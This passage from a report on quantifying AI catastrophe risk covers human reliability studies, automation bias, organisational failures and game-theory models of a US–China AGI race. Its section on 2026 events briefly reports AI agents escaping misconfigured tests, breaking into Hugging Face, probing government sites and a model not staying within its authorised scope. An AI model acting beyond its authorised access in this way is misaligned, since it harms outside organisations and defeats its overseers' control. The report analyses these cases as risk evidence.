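| Isolate a leaking steam generator | 0 of 14 |
| The same, with failed radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 |
| The same, with two of three level gauges wrong | 7 of 10 |
| Start emergency cooling later, but before core damage, after failing the previous task | 0 of 7 |

(A simulator problem reduced the number of usable crews from 14 to 10 in the second type of accident.)

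The written procedure was to start emergency cooling when two gauges fell below 12%, but two of the three gauges were faulty, so this could never happen. Most crews were also busy trying to restore the normal water supply and did not stop to question the readings. The three successes were not reassuring either, because two of those crews started the cooling for the wrong reason.

Even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the analysts' remaining predictions differed by a factor of about ten for one type of accident and up to about a hundred for the other. Many teams underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. One team put it at 2.5% for a task at which every crew failed, because it had assumed that crews following the right procedure would diagnose the problem correctly. No method gave consistently high or low predictions, so an assessor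 cannot ensure a cautious estimate by choosing a particular method.

Most teams made the opposite mistake about dependence. They followed the handbook's approach, which led them to expect that crews who had failed to start the cooling early would have trouble starting it later too. All seven of those crews did start it later, because the worsening state of the plant gave them new information. The NRC concluded that analysts should pay more attention to how a situation develops and less to fixed features such as whether the crew or the location is the same.

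The study provided little evidence about rare errors. When none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 13%, so predictions that differ by a factor of a thousand can both fit the data. This is a serious limitation because risk assessments often depend on small error probabilities. The evidence was much stronger for hard tasks, where the predictions tended to be too optimistic.

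A smaller American study helped to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) compared the predictions of nine teams with the performance of four crews. This time several teams used the same method, and all could visit the plant and interview its staff. Teams using the same method mostly agreed to within a factor of ten, though those using SPAR-H were less consistent. All four crews failed the hardest task, whose difficulty many teams had again underestimated.

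Liao and colleagues attributed much of the remaining disagreement to choices that the methods leave open, such as how finely to divide a task and how to rate each factor. Studying the task in more detail helped analysts understand it but did not necessarily improve their numerical estimates. Newer methods model thinking in more detail or simulate how conditions change over time. But Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, found that a shortage of good data and reliance on expert judgement still limit the field.

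An assessor who uses such a method for AI should therefore carry a wide range through the rest of the calculation. If the estimated chance of an error is 2%, a spread of a factor of a hundred means anything from 0.2% to 20%. If the decision would differ across that range, putting the actual operators through a realistic exercise would be better than refining the multipliers.

### A person and an AI looking for the same hazards

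Reactor crews had instruments that sometimes failed, but operators increasingly share the work of noticing danger with AI systems. Whether this makes the work safer depends on how often the person and the AI make the same mistakes.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, raised this point in a reply to the creators of LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. They had concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objected that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. Suppose that a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant finds 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a hazard with a probability of

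0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The researcher alone misses 20%, so an AI that fails the test would still prevent most of the researcher's oversights. Radpour finds independence plausible because AI doesn't get tired or used to dangerous routines.

But some hazards may be harder for both to find. Suppose half of the hazards are obvious and half are obscure. The researcher finds 95% of the obvious ones and 65% of the obscure ones, while the AI finds 90% and 50%. Their averages are still 80% and 70%, but together they now miss 0.5% of the obvious hazards and 17.5% of the obscure ones, or 9% overall. That is one and a half times as many as in the independent case, even though neither has influenced the other.

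A researcher who trusts the assistant may also take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong and look less carefully. The table assumes that the researcher acts on every warning, and varies only how many of the assistant's misses the researcher still catches.

| Share of the AI's misses that the researcher catches | Hazards missed by both |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 33% | 20% (the same as the researcher alone) |
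| 20% | 24% |

At 40%, nearly all of the benefit is gone. In general, if the person alone misses a share *h* of hazards and the AI alone misses a share *a*, adding the AI helps only if the person catches more than 1 − *h*/*a* of what the AI misses. A weaker AI therefore requires a more watchful person. If the AI finds 60% of hazards, the person must catch more than half of what it misses, up from a third.

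The result is different for someone who performs badly alone. Radpour gives the example of a tired researcher on a night shift who finds only 50% of hazards. Even if this person stopped looking and obeyed the AI, the share of missed hazards would fall from 50% to 30%.

However, people do not obey every warning. If the researcher in the 40% case ignores one in twenty correct warnings, that adds 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 21.5%, which is worse than having no AI. People who receive many false alarms may also start to dismiss the real ones, so Radpour underrates false alarms by treating them as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards.

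Evidence from practice supports a smaller gain than the independent case suggests. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a reduction of about 45%, compared with 70% in the laboratory example, although the detection rates may also have differed. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that adding a human overseer to a good AI system makes it safer.

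### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without enough checking. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic experiment in which students watched gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that announced important events, and were told that the aid was not perfectly reliable but the gauges were. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, about 65% of responses followed the aid.

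If the laboratory researcher's attention fell in the same proportion, from 80% to about 49%, the researcher and the AI together would miss 15% of hazards, which is still better than the researcher alone but much worse than 6%. The comparison is rough because students in a simulation have less at stake and less training than people who work with dangerous materials.

Professionals are also prone to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

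| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right but a great deal when it was wrong. An assessor who tested people only with a correctly working AI would therefore miss the main benefit of employing experts. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. A wrong suggestion may also sway people more than no suggestion would.

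In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. If this pattern also holds for military staff, a short introductory course could make them rely on AI more without teaching them when it fails. SPAR-H would miss this effect because it treats more training as always helpful. However, the participants were members of the public, and a survey task cannot reproduce the pressure or discipline of a real command post.

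These experiments suggest that an assessor should measure how people perform when the AI is wrong, using the people and the AI system in question. This takes a fairly large sample. In the laboratory example, the assessor wants to know whether the researchers catch more than a third of the AI's misses. If they actually catch 40%, the assessor needs about 200 misses before a 95% confidence interval is likely to exclude one third. The assessor should also spread the tests over a long period, because people who expect frequent tests stay more alert than they would in ordinary work.

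Having people record their own findings before they see the AI's may also help, because the AI's failure to flag a problem then cannot mislead them during the inspection. They may still make less effort because they know the AI will check afterwards. The work also takes longer, which gives a busy organisation a reason to drop the rule.

### Causes in the organisation

Managers usually decide how many commands a reviewer has to approve per hour and whether anybody acts on the reviewer's objections. According to the research that Xiao and colleagues reviewed, human failure accounts for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but they warn that the label "human error" tends to hide the underlying causes. In the fatal Uber crash, for example, managers rarely checked on the operators.

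*Putting the Humanity into Inhuman Systems* (Salmon, Carden and Hancock, 2021) extends this argument to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. It proposes controls on the system's designers and within the system itself, along with external regulation, operating procedures and monitoring. The proposal helps an assessor look for failures outside the control room, but it does not provide probabilities.

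Organisational failures can occur even during safety testing. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its AI agents reach real organisations. The agents' abilities affected what they could do once outside, but they got outside because of how people had set up the tests. The mistake resembles that of the operator in the Reactor Safety Study who forgot to reopen a valve. Such an error may have no effect for weeks, until somebody needs the barrier it disabled.

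The disclosure is good evidence that assessors should include a failed test environment among their scenarios. To estimate how often such failures happen, they would also need to know how many similar tests stayed contained. A developer could collect that information by recording every test and every configuration error, including those that caused no harm.

Organisational causes also matter because they can affect many tasks at once. Suppose a company runs 100 tests a year and each has a 0.1% chance of an open connection to the outside. If engineers configure every test separately, the chance of at least one open connection is 9.5%, and two or more are very unlikely. If all the tests use one shared template with a 0.1% chance of containing the error, the chance of any open connection is only 0.1%, but an error exposes all 100 tests. The expected number of exposed tests is 0.1 a year in both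 cases. The template makes a small incident rarer and a very large one much more likely, which an assessor would see on a risk curve but not in an average.

### A single multiplier for people and organisations

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology proposed to put all of these influences into one number. They argue in *The Missing Variable* (2025) that standard formulas for risk have no explicit place for the way people, technology and organisations interact. They therefore add a value for *socio-technical alignment*, or STA, to Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios:

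R = STA × {(sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ)}

Here fᵢ is the likelihood of scenario sᵢ and cᵢ describes its consequences. STA can be any number above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 means that the parts of the system work well together and reduce the risk, while a value above 1 means that they make it worse. It depends on three components:

- *technical* alignment, such as whether operators can understand what the AI does and where its limits are;
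- *human* alignment, which includes their competence and their trust in the system;
- *organisational* alignment, for example the safety culture and the quality of training.

Flehmig and colleagues applied the idea to a system for supplying ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can respond before an automatic shutdown. The researchers compared a simple design with one that adds a monitor for the AI and a check on its input data. In a conventional analysis, the second design would appear safer because it misses fewer leaks. But operators may not understand the monitor, or may not know what to do when it contradicts the AI, so these safeguards could increase the risk.

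This is a valuable warning against counting safeguards without studying the people who have to use them. However, the case study is entirely qualitative. It assigns no STA value to either design, and it does not use accident data to find out which is safer. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a formal validation, and they leave measuring the three components to future work.

The upper limit of 2 has no stated empirical basis and is hard to reconcile with the evidence on human error. In SPAR-H's 1995 edition, poor teamwork alone multiplied the chance of an error by 10. That figure came from judgement, but the Halden results also suggest large effects. Misleading instruments raised the share of crews that failed from none to half in one accident, and from none to seven in ten in the other.

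The largest possible effect also depends on how much the system relies on people. In a calm year in the electricity case, the staff fail to stop half of the successful intrusions, so even a complete collapse of the organisation could only double the number of blackouts. If the staff normally failed only 5% of the time, the same collapse would multiply blackouts by 20. A fixed cap of 2 would understate the danger most for the systems that people normally protect best. There is no similar limit in the other direction, so a company with a high opinion of its own safety culture could be tempted to choose a value of 0.01, which would reduce the estimated risk a hundredfold.

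Flehmig and colleagues also do not specify how to combine the scale's three components or how to weight them. They use the multiplication sign to indicate "interaction", but do not state whether STA changes the likelihoods, the consequences or both. If it multiplied likelihoods, a probability of 0.6 could become 1.2. A single value for the whole list also cannot represent a safeguard that makes some accidents less likely and others more likely, as the hydrogen monitor might.

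Double counting is also a risk. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional formula can already include socio-technical influences indirectly, though analysts may neglect them. SPAR-H includes them through its work processes factor, which covers safety culture, supervision and communication and changes the probability of a particular human error. An assessor who raised that probability because of poor supervision and then applied an STA of 1.5 would count the same weakness twice.

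The three components are more useful as a checklist than as a multiplier. In the hydrogen system, an assessor could use them to identify the steps that the new monitor affects, such as noticing a warning and acting on it in time. Re-estimating the probabilities of those steps for each design would show which effect is larger and whether better training would make the monitor worthwhile.

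## Modelling how rival states race or hold back

Human reliability analysis can estimate how much more often people fail when they are short of time, but not how likely a government is to rush them because it fears that a rival will finish first. An assessor needs a model of the rivalry to estimate how likely states are to give up safety for speed.

Most such models use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The modeller lists each state's options and gives each state a *payoff* for every outcome, a number for how much that state values it. An outcome is stable, or a *Nash equilibrium*, if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice. These models usually describe a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people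 in nearly every field.

Researchers disagree mainly about which of two games the race resembles. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. If the prisoner's dilemma is the right model, assessors should expect a race unless the payoffs change. If the trust dilemma is, both racing and restraint are possible, and much depends on what each government believes about the other.

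### A race between two equal countries

An invented example shows why the published models reach different conclusions. Two equally capable countries each choose to race or to pause, where pausing means developing AI slowly and safely. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, while a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both countries. If only one country races, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, in which case nobody wins. If there is no catastrophe, a country that races alone wins with a probability of 0.9, and countries that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning.

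Suppose that the rival pauses. A country that also pauses can expect 0.5. If it races, it can expect

0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C* = 0.765 − 0.15*C*

Pausing is therefore better once *C* exceeds 0.265 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.77. At that value, the step down from losing to catastrophe is 1.77 times as large as the step from winning to losing.

If the rival races, the better choice depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If it adds none, a country that pauses can expect 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15*C*, and one that races can expect 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better by 0.34 however terrible the catastrophe would be, because pausing does not make it less likely.

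But if each racer creates an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, two racers create a 27.75% risk (1 − 0.85²). Racing is then worth 0.361 − 0.2775*C*, the catastrophe term no longer cancels out when racing is compared with pausing, and pausing is better once *C* exceeds 2.17. A third possibility is that only the winner's system can do harm, so a pausing country makes the world safer if it wins despite its slower pace.

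| What determines the risk | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% if anyone races; a second racer adds nothing | *C* above 1.77 | Never |
| 15% if the winner raced | *C* above 1.96 | *C* above 21.7 |
| An independent 15% for each racer | *C* above 1.77 | *C* above 2.17 |

Two governments that both put *C* at 5 would face a trust dilemma under either of the first two assumptions. Under the last assumption, both would pause even if they didn't trust each other.

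### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory of the AGI race on this cancellation. One country, the leader, deploys AGI first, and the other becomes the follower. If the winner takes everything, their payoffs are:

Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Here *V* is the value of AGI, *I* the cost of the project, *D* the damage each country suffers in a catastrophe, and π the chance that the system is safe. The two payoffs are equal when *V* = *I* ÷ π, which does not depend on *D*. Above this threshold, each country wants to be first. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π. Tan calls the values of *V* between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries there deploy a system from which they expect to lose.

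For example, with π = 0.85, *I* = 1 and *D* = 20, countries race to deploy once AGI is worth 1.18, but deployment is worthwhile only once AGI is worth 4.71. If the damage from a catastrophe, *D*, rises to 100, the threshold for worthwhile deployment rises to 18.8, while countries still race from 1.18. A worse catastrophe therefore makes reckless deployment no less likely and widens the range of AGI values for which deployment is reckless. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

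If a country thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, the catastrophe no longer cancels out and becomes a reason to race. Suppose a government puts the chance of safety at 85% for its own system and 80% for the rival's. With *D* at 20, going first is worth an extra 20 × 0.05 = 1, which covers the entire cost of the project, so the government would deploy first even if AGI had no economic value. Tan attributes similar reasoning to the heads of several AI companies.

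Because the race results from the payoffs, Tan expects little from voluntary pauses and proposes changing the payoffs instead. The leader could post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to align the leader's decision with the interests of both countries, and Tan admits nobody could pay that if *D* is global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the countries could agree in advance to share the winnings. With *D* at 20, the follower would need about 43% of them.

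The cancellation is correct algebra, but it assumes only two possible outcomes, that this country deploys or that its rival does. If neither deploying is also possible, a country can avoid the catastrophe by pausing as long as its rival does the same, and *D* matters again. Tan answers that the race has already begun, so the rival's acceleration is the default. Tan's evidence is that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of disaster, but two countries in a trust dilemma would have sped up too.

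The assumption about how much risk a second racer adds matters just as much. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explicitly assumes that the first superintelligence would defeat or block any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. A commenter on the post notes that if a loser's system could also cause one, pausing might be the best choice whatever the rival did. In the example of two equal countries, if a second racer raised the risk even modestly, from 15% to 20%, pausing against a racing rival would be better than racing once *C* exceeded 6.3.

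How much risk a second country's AI project adds is partly a technical question. If both countries use the same training methods and the danger lies in a flaw in those methods, the second project may add little risk. If the danger comes from separate accidents, such as a failed test environment or a stolen model, the second project may add almost as much risk as the first.

### When restraint is stable

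Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out for RAND where one game turns into the other. The first country to build AGI receives *A* and the second receives *B*. Both lose *c* if AGI arrives after either of them has accelerated. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

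(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a trust dilemma if the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. With the numbers from the example it is 0.4, so restraint can be stable once the shared cost exceeds 0.4. At a 15% risk, that corresponds to a *C* of 2.67. The figure is higher than 1.77 because in this model the winner still collects the prize when the shared cost arises.

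In the LessWrong post's model, the race becomes a trust dilemma when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), where catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good. This boundary is 10% for *k* = 9 and 1% for *k* = 99. How bad it would be to lose does not affect the boundary, because it depends only on what a country would do if its rival paused, and in the model nobody can lose to a rival that has paused.

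The cost of losing does affect how much trust a country needs. In the example where a second racer adds no risk, let *q* be the probability that the rival will pause. Pausing is the better choice if

*q* > 0.34 ÷ (0.15*C* + 0.075)

| *C* | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 22% |

So *C* matters a great deal when the rival might hold back, even if it cancels out against a rival that is certain to race.

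Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. They say racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and if states care above all about survival. But if both are true, a rival has good reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished, which could start a war between great powers. Losing control of a system that can defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it. Even if that country keeps control, the few people who command the system could overthrow its government. A state that wants to survive should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

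Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for each country if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the country it leaves behind. (The printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will. They conclude that the countries' means of checking on each other could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But this depends on the high payoff for mutual restraint. If that payoff were 3 instead of 10, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 2.

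A rational government could race even if it is fully aware of the danger. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one and become dominant if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the risk of Chinese dominance to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the government cared no more about humanity than before.

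Governments can revise their choices many times before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues also modelled repeated rounds, in which countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose the advantage of accelerating exceeds the shared cost by 0.1. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any given round, restraint is stable only if careful development earns more than 0.1 extra per round. If the chance is 10%, it has to earn only 0.011 extra. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. It is also doubtful that careful development earns more at all when customers pay for the newest model.

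Countries in a repeated game can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats, which can support cooperation when AGI is far off. However, repetition makes competition worse in the model from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND. The stable outcome of a single round in that model is mutual sabotage. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike also worsen the competition. Conditions for cooperation appear only after Root adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

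### A leader and a laggard

Because two countries are rarely equal, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one starts with an advantage. Each country can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that country wins. The model produces four possible "worlds". In *Preemption* both countries race, in *Safe Harmony* both pause, in *Trust* they face a trust dilemma, and in *Subversion* the leader pauses while the laggard races.

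The boundaries depend on the size of the winner's advantage and on technological uncertainty. More uncertainty makes speed less decisive in their formulas, so a country gains less by racing. For two equal countries, the formulas give these values:

| Conditions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty | 0.76 | 2.16 |
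| Loser keeps 30% of the value, low uncertainty | 0.81 | 5.91 |

The trust dilemma occurs between the two values. The second row suggests that governments very sure that superintelligence is within reach may be the most dangerous.

Suppose that one country is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, under the conditions in the first row. If *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56, the result is Subversion. The laggard takes the risk of racing because racing alone raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader holds back because it still wins 62% of the time, and its system is safe if it wins. It accepts the lower chance of winning to avoid causing the catastrophe itself. Persuading the leader to be careful is not enough in this case, because the laggard must be persuaded too. This outcome can't occur in a model of two identical countries.

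Roussel and colleagues describe their model as evidence that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The model supports this for some values of *C*, but the result depends on the assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous. They acknowledge that a losing country might later build its own.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016, started this line of research. Its model gives states and companies a finer choice. Each state or company, called a team, picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill, which varies at random between 0 and an upper limit, minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster. *Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity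 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster according to their formulas when the upper limit of skill is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
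| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more hostility increase the danger in these cases. Information can increase it too, because a team that sees a competitor close behind will cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about its own position has less reason to take that risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance was always the safest condition, but that full information could be safer than private information when enmity was weak and the teams differed little in skill.

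This seems to contradict Abraham and colleagues, who want the United States and China to exchange information and verify each other's commitments, but the effect depends on what the countries learn. Evidence that a rival is keeping an agreement makes restraint safer, while evidence that it is almost ready to deploy is a reason to hurry. An inspection may well reveal both. Tan expects monitoring to slow a race while both sides are far from the goal and to speed it up near the end, when the country that is behind learns it is about to lose.

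Monitoring can also reveal too much, a problem Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but a government will refuse inspections that could also expose its military secrets. Coe and Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence is a favourable case for monitoring, because it would require enormous data centres that satellites can see and would be distinct from civilian AI. The distinction from civilian AI seems doubtful, because the industry sells its most capable models to the public. A data centre training the next commercial product may look much the same from above as one training a superintelligence.

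### Unknown payoffs and divided governments

The most basic objection to all these models is that nobody can observe the payoffs. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but the same surveys would support other numbers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while one earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. In the example of two equal countries, at a 5% risk, pausing when the rival also pauses is better only if *C* exceeds 7.1. At 31%, the threshold is 0.39.

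*C* is even harder to estimate, because no survey can establish how a government ranks extinction against defeat. Leaders may also have personal goals that no strategist would attribute to a state. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that someone who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing has a personal reason to build it quickly.

A state is not a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies' choices. In the United States, however, private companies decide when to train and release most models, and they compete with each other as well as with China. Roussel and colleagues add that a president who faces an election every four years may favour short-term choices that harm the country in the long run.

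Leaders also act on the risk they perceive, which may differ greatly from the actual risk. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising and that a moratorium may be closer than people assume. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. Most of these steps required little of governments. Perceptions can also differ between countries, and one unconcerned government may be enough to start a race. If one country puts *C* at 5 and the other puts it at 1, the second will always race. The first will then race too, unless a second racer adds enough risk to deter it.

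Most of the models also offer only two options, racing or holding back. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make itself more resilient to whatever happens instead of trying to win or slow the race. Experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) weigh whether the greatest danger is the race itself or the ambiguous period before AGI, which a model of the final stage of the race would miss.

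These are good reasons not to treat a game as a forecast, and few of the modellers do. Abraham and colleagues present theirs as a neutral way to compare strategies. An assessor can use a game model to find which assumption a conclusion depends on. People who disagree about whether states will race often argue about the character of the Chinese or American government. As the example of two equal countries shows, two people might agree about both governments and still disagree about whether they will race, because only one of them thinks a second project adds risk.

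That assumption affects the risk estimate in a second way. Suppose an assessor believes that there is a 50% chance that both countries race, a 30% chance that only one does and a 20% chance that neither does. If each racer brings an independent 15% risk, the overall risk of catastrophe is

0.5 × 0.2775 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.184

If a second racer adds nothing, the risk is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The assessor should report the risk separately for no racers, one and two, and state the assumption made about the second racer. The models described here do not cover how leaders behave once a confrontation has begun. Wargames and historical records are better evidence for that.

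### The race in 2026

The models mostly describe states, but they can be compared with several events of 2026, many of which involved companies. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

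OpenAI paused training again in September, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

If racing were always the best choice, a leading company would not stop while its competitors continued. However, the harm in these cases fell heavily on the developer responsible, whose reputation and customers were at stake. In Tan's theory, harm that falls on one developer does slow a race, and only harm shared by all the racers cancels out. The pauses are stronger evidence against Tan's claim that "warning shots" (disasters short of catastrophe) will not slow a race by themselves. Even so, the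 pauses with a known end date lasted only weeks, and pauses by companies are weak evidence of what a government would do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported in September. In a trust dilemma, one would hope to see a competitor match an offer in this way. But admitting evaluators is the only one of the three measures that a company can take alone, and it does not require anyone to slow down.

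On 29 September, six American technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Katzke and Futerman class a public promise as a relatively weak commitment because the only penalty for breaking it is a loss of credibility. The accord also lacks the forfeitable deposits that Tan recommends. Because it covers only American companies, it gives China little reason to expect restraint from the American government.

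Trump ruled out restraint in late September, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). This fits a prisoner's dilemma, but also a trust dilemma in which he expects China to keep racing. It could also mean that he thinks the risk is small. Mutual racing is stable in all three cases, so an assessor cannot tell from the race alone which game the countries are playing.

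The talks with China are more informative, because talking helps little in a prisoner's dilemma unless it changes the payoffs. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). News of each other's accidents might lead both governments to raise their estimates of the risk, but neither would learn from it whether the other is holding back. Governments also have reasons to hold talks they don't expect to succeed, so the dialogue is only weak evidence of a trust dilemma.

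On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. A central office could make the United States behave a little more like the single player it is in the models, but it is too early to know what the office will do.

An assessor could tell the two games apart only by seeing how one country acts when it has good evidence that the other has paused. If it also pauses, the race was a trust dilemma, and if it speeds up, the race was probably a prisoner's dilemma. As of early October 2026, neither government has had such evidence about the other, so an assessor has to calculate the risk for both games.

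## Estimating how leaders act in a crisis

Game models can explain why two countries race, but an assessor may also need to know what a president would do after a rival's drone sinks a ship. For evidence, the assessor can look to historians' records of what leaders did in past crises, exercises in which people play leaders, and, since about 2024, studies in which language models play them.

### Counting past wars

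Small wars are common enough to count. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite a tally of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in any year since the data began in 1946.

Statistical systems can learn from such records. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, distinguished countries about to become unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy, two years ahead. Most warnings from a system this accurate can still be false. Suppose instability begins in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and the system classifies 80% of both groups correctly. It would give 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones, so a warning would mean only a 7.5% chance of instability. An assessor who read the 80% as the chance of instability would overstate the risk more than tenfold.

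There is hardly any data on war between great powers. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in dozens of smaller conflicts, and none of these became a direct war between them. If there were 40 such conflicts, that record is compatible with a chance of up to about 7% that any given one would escalate to direct war. The count also depends on which countries qualify as great powers. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea, so there is at least one case if China was a great power in 1950.

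### From a small war to a large one

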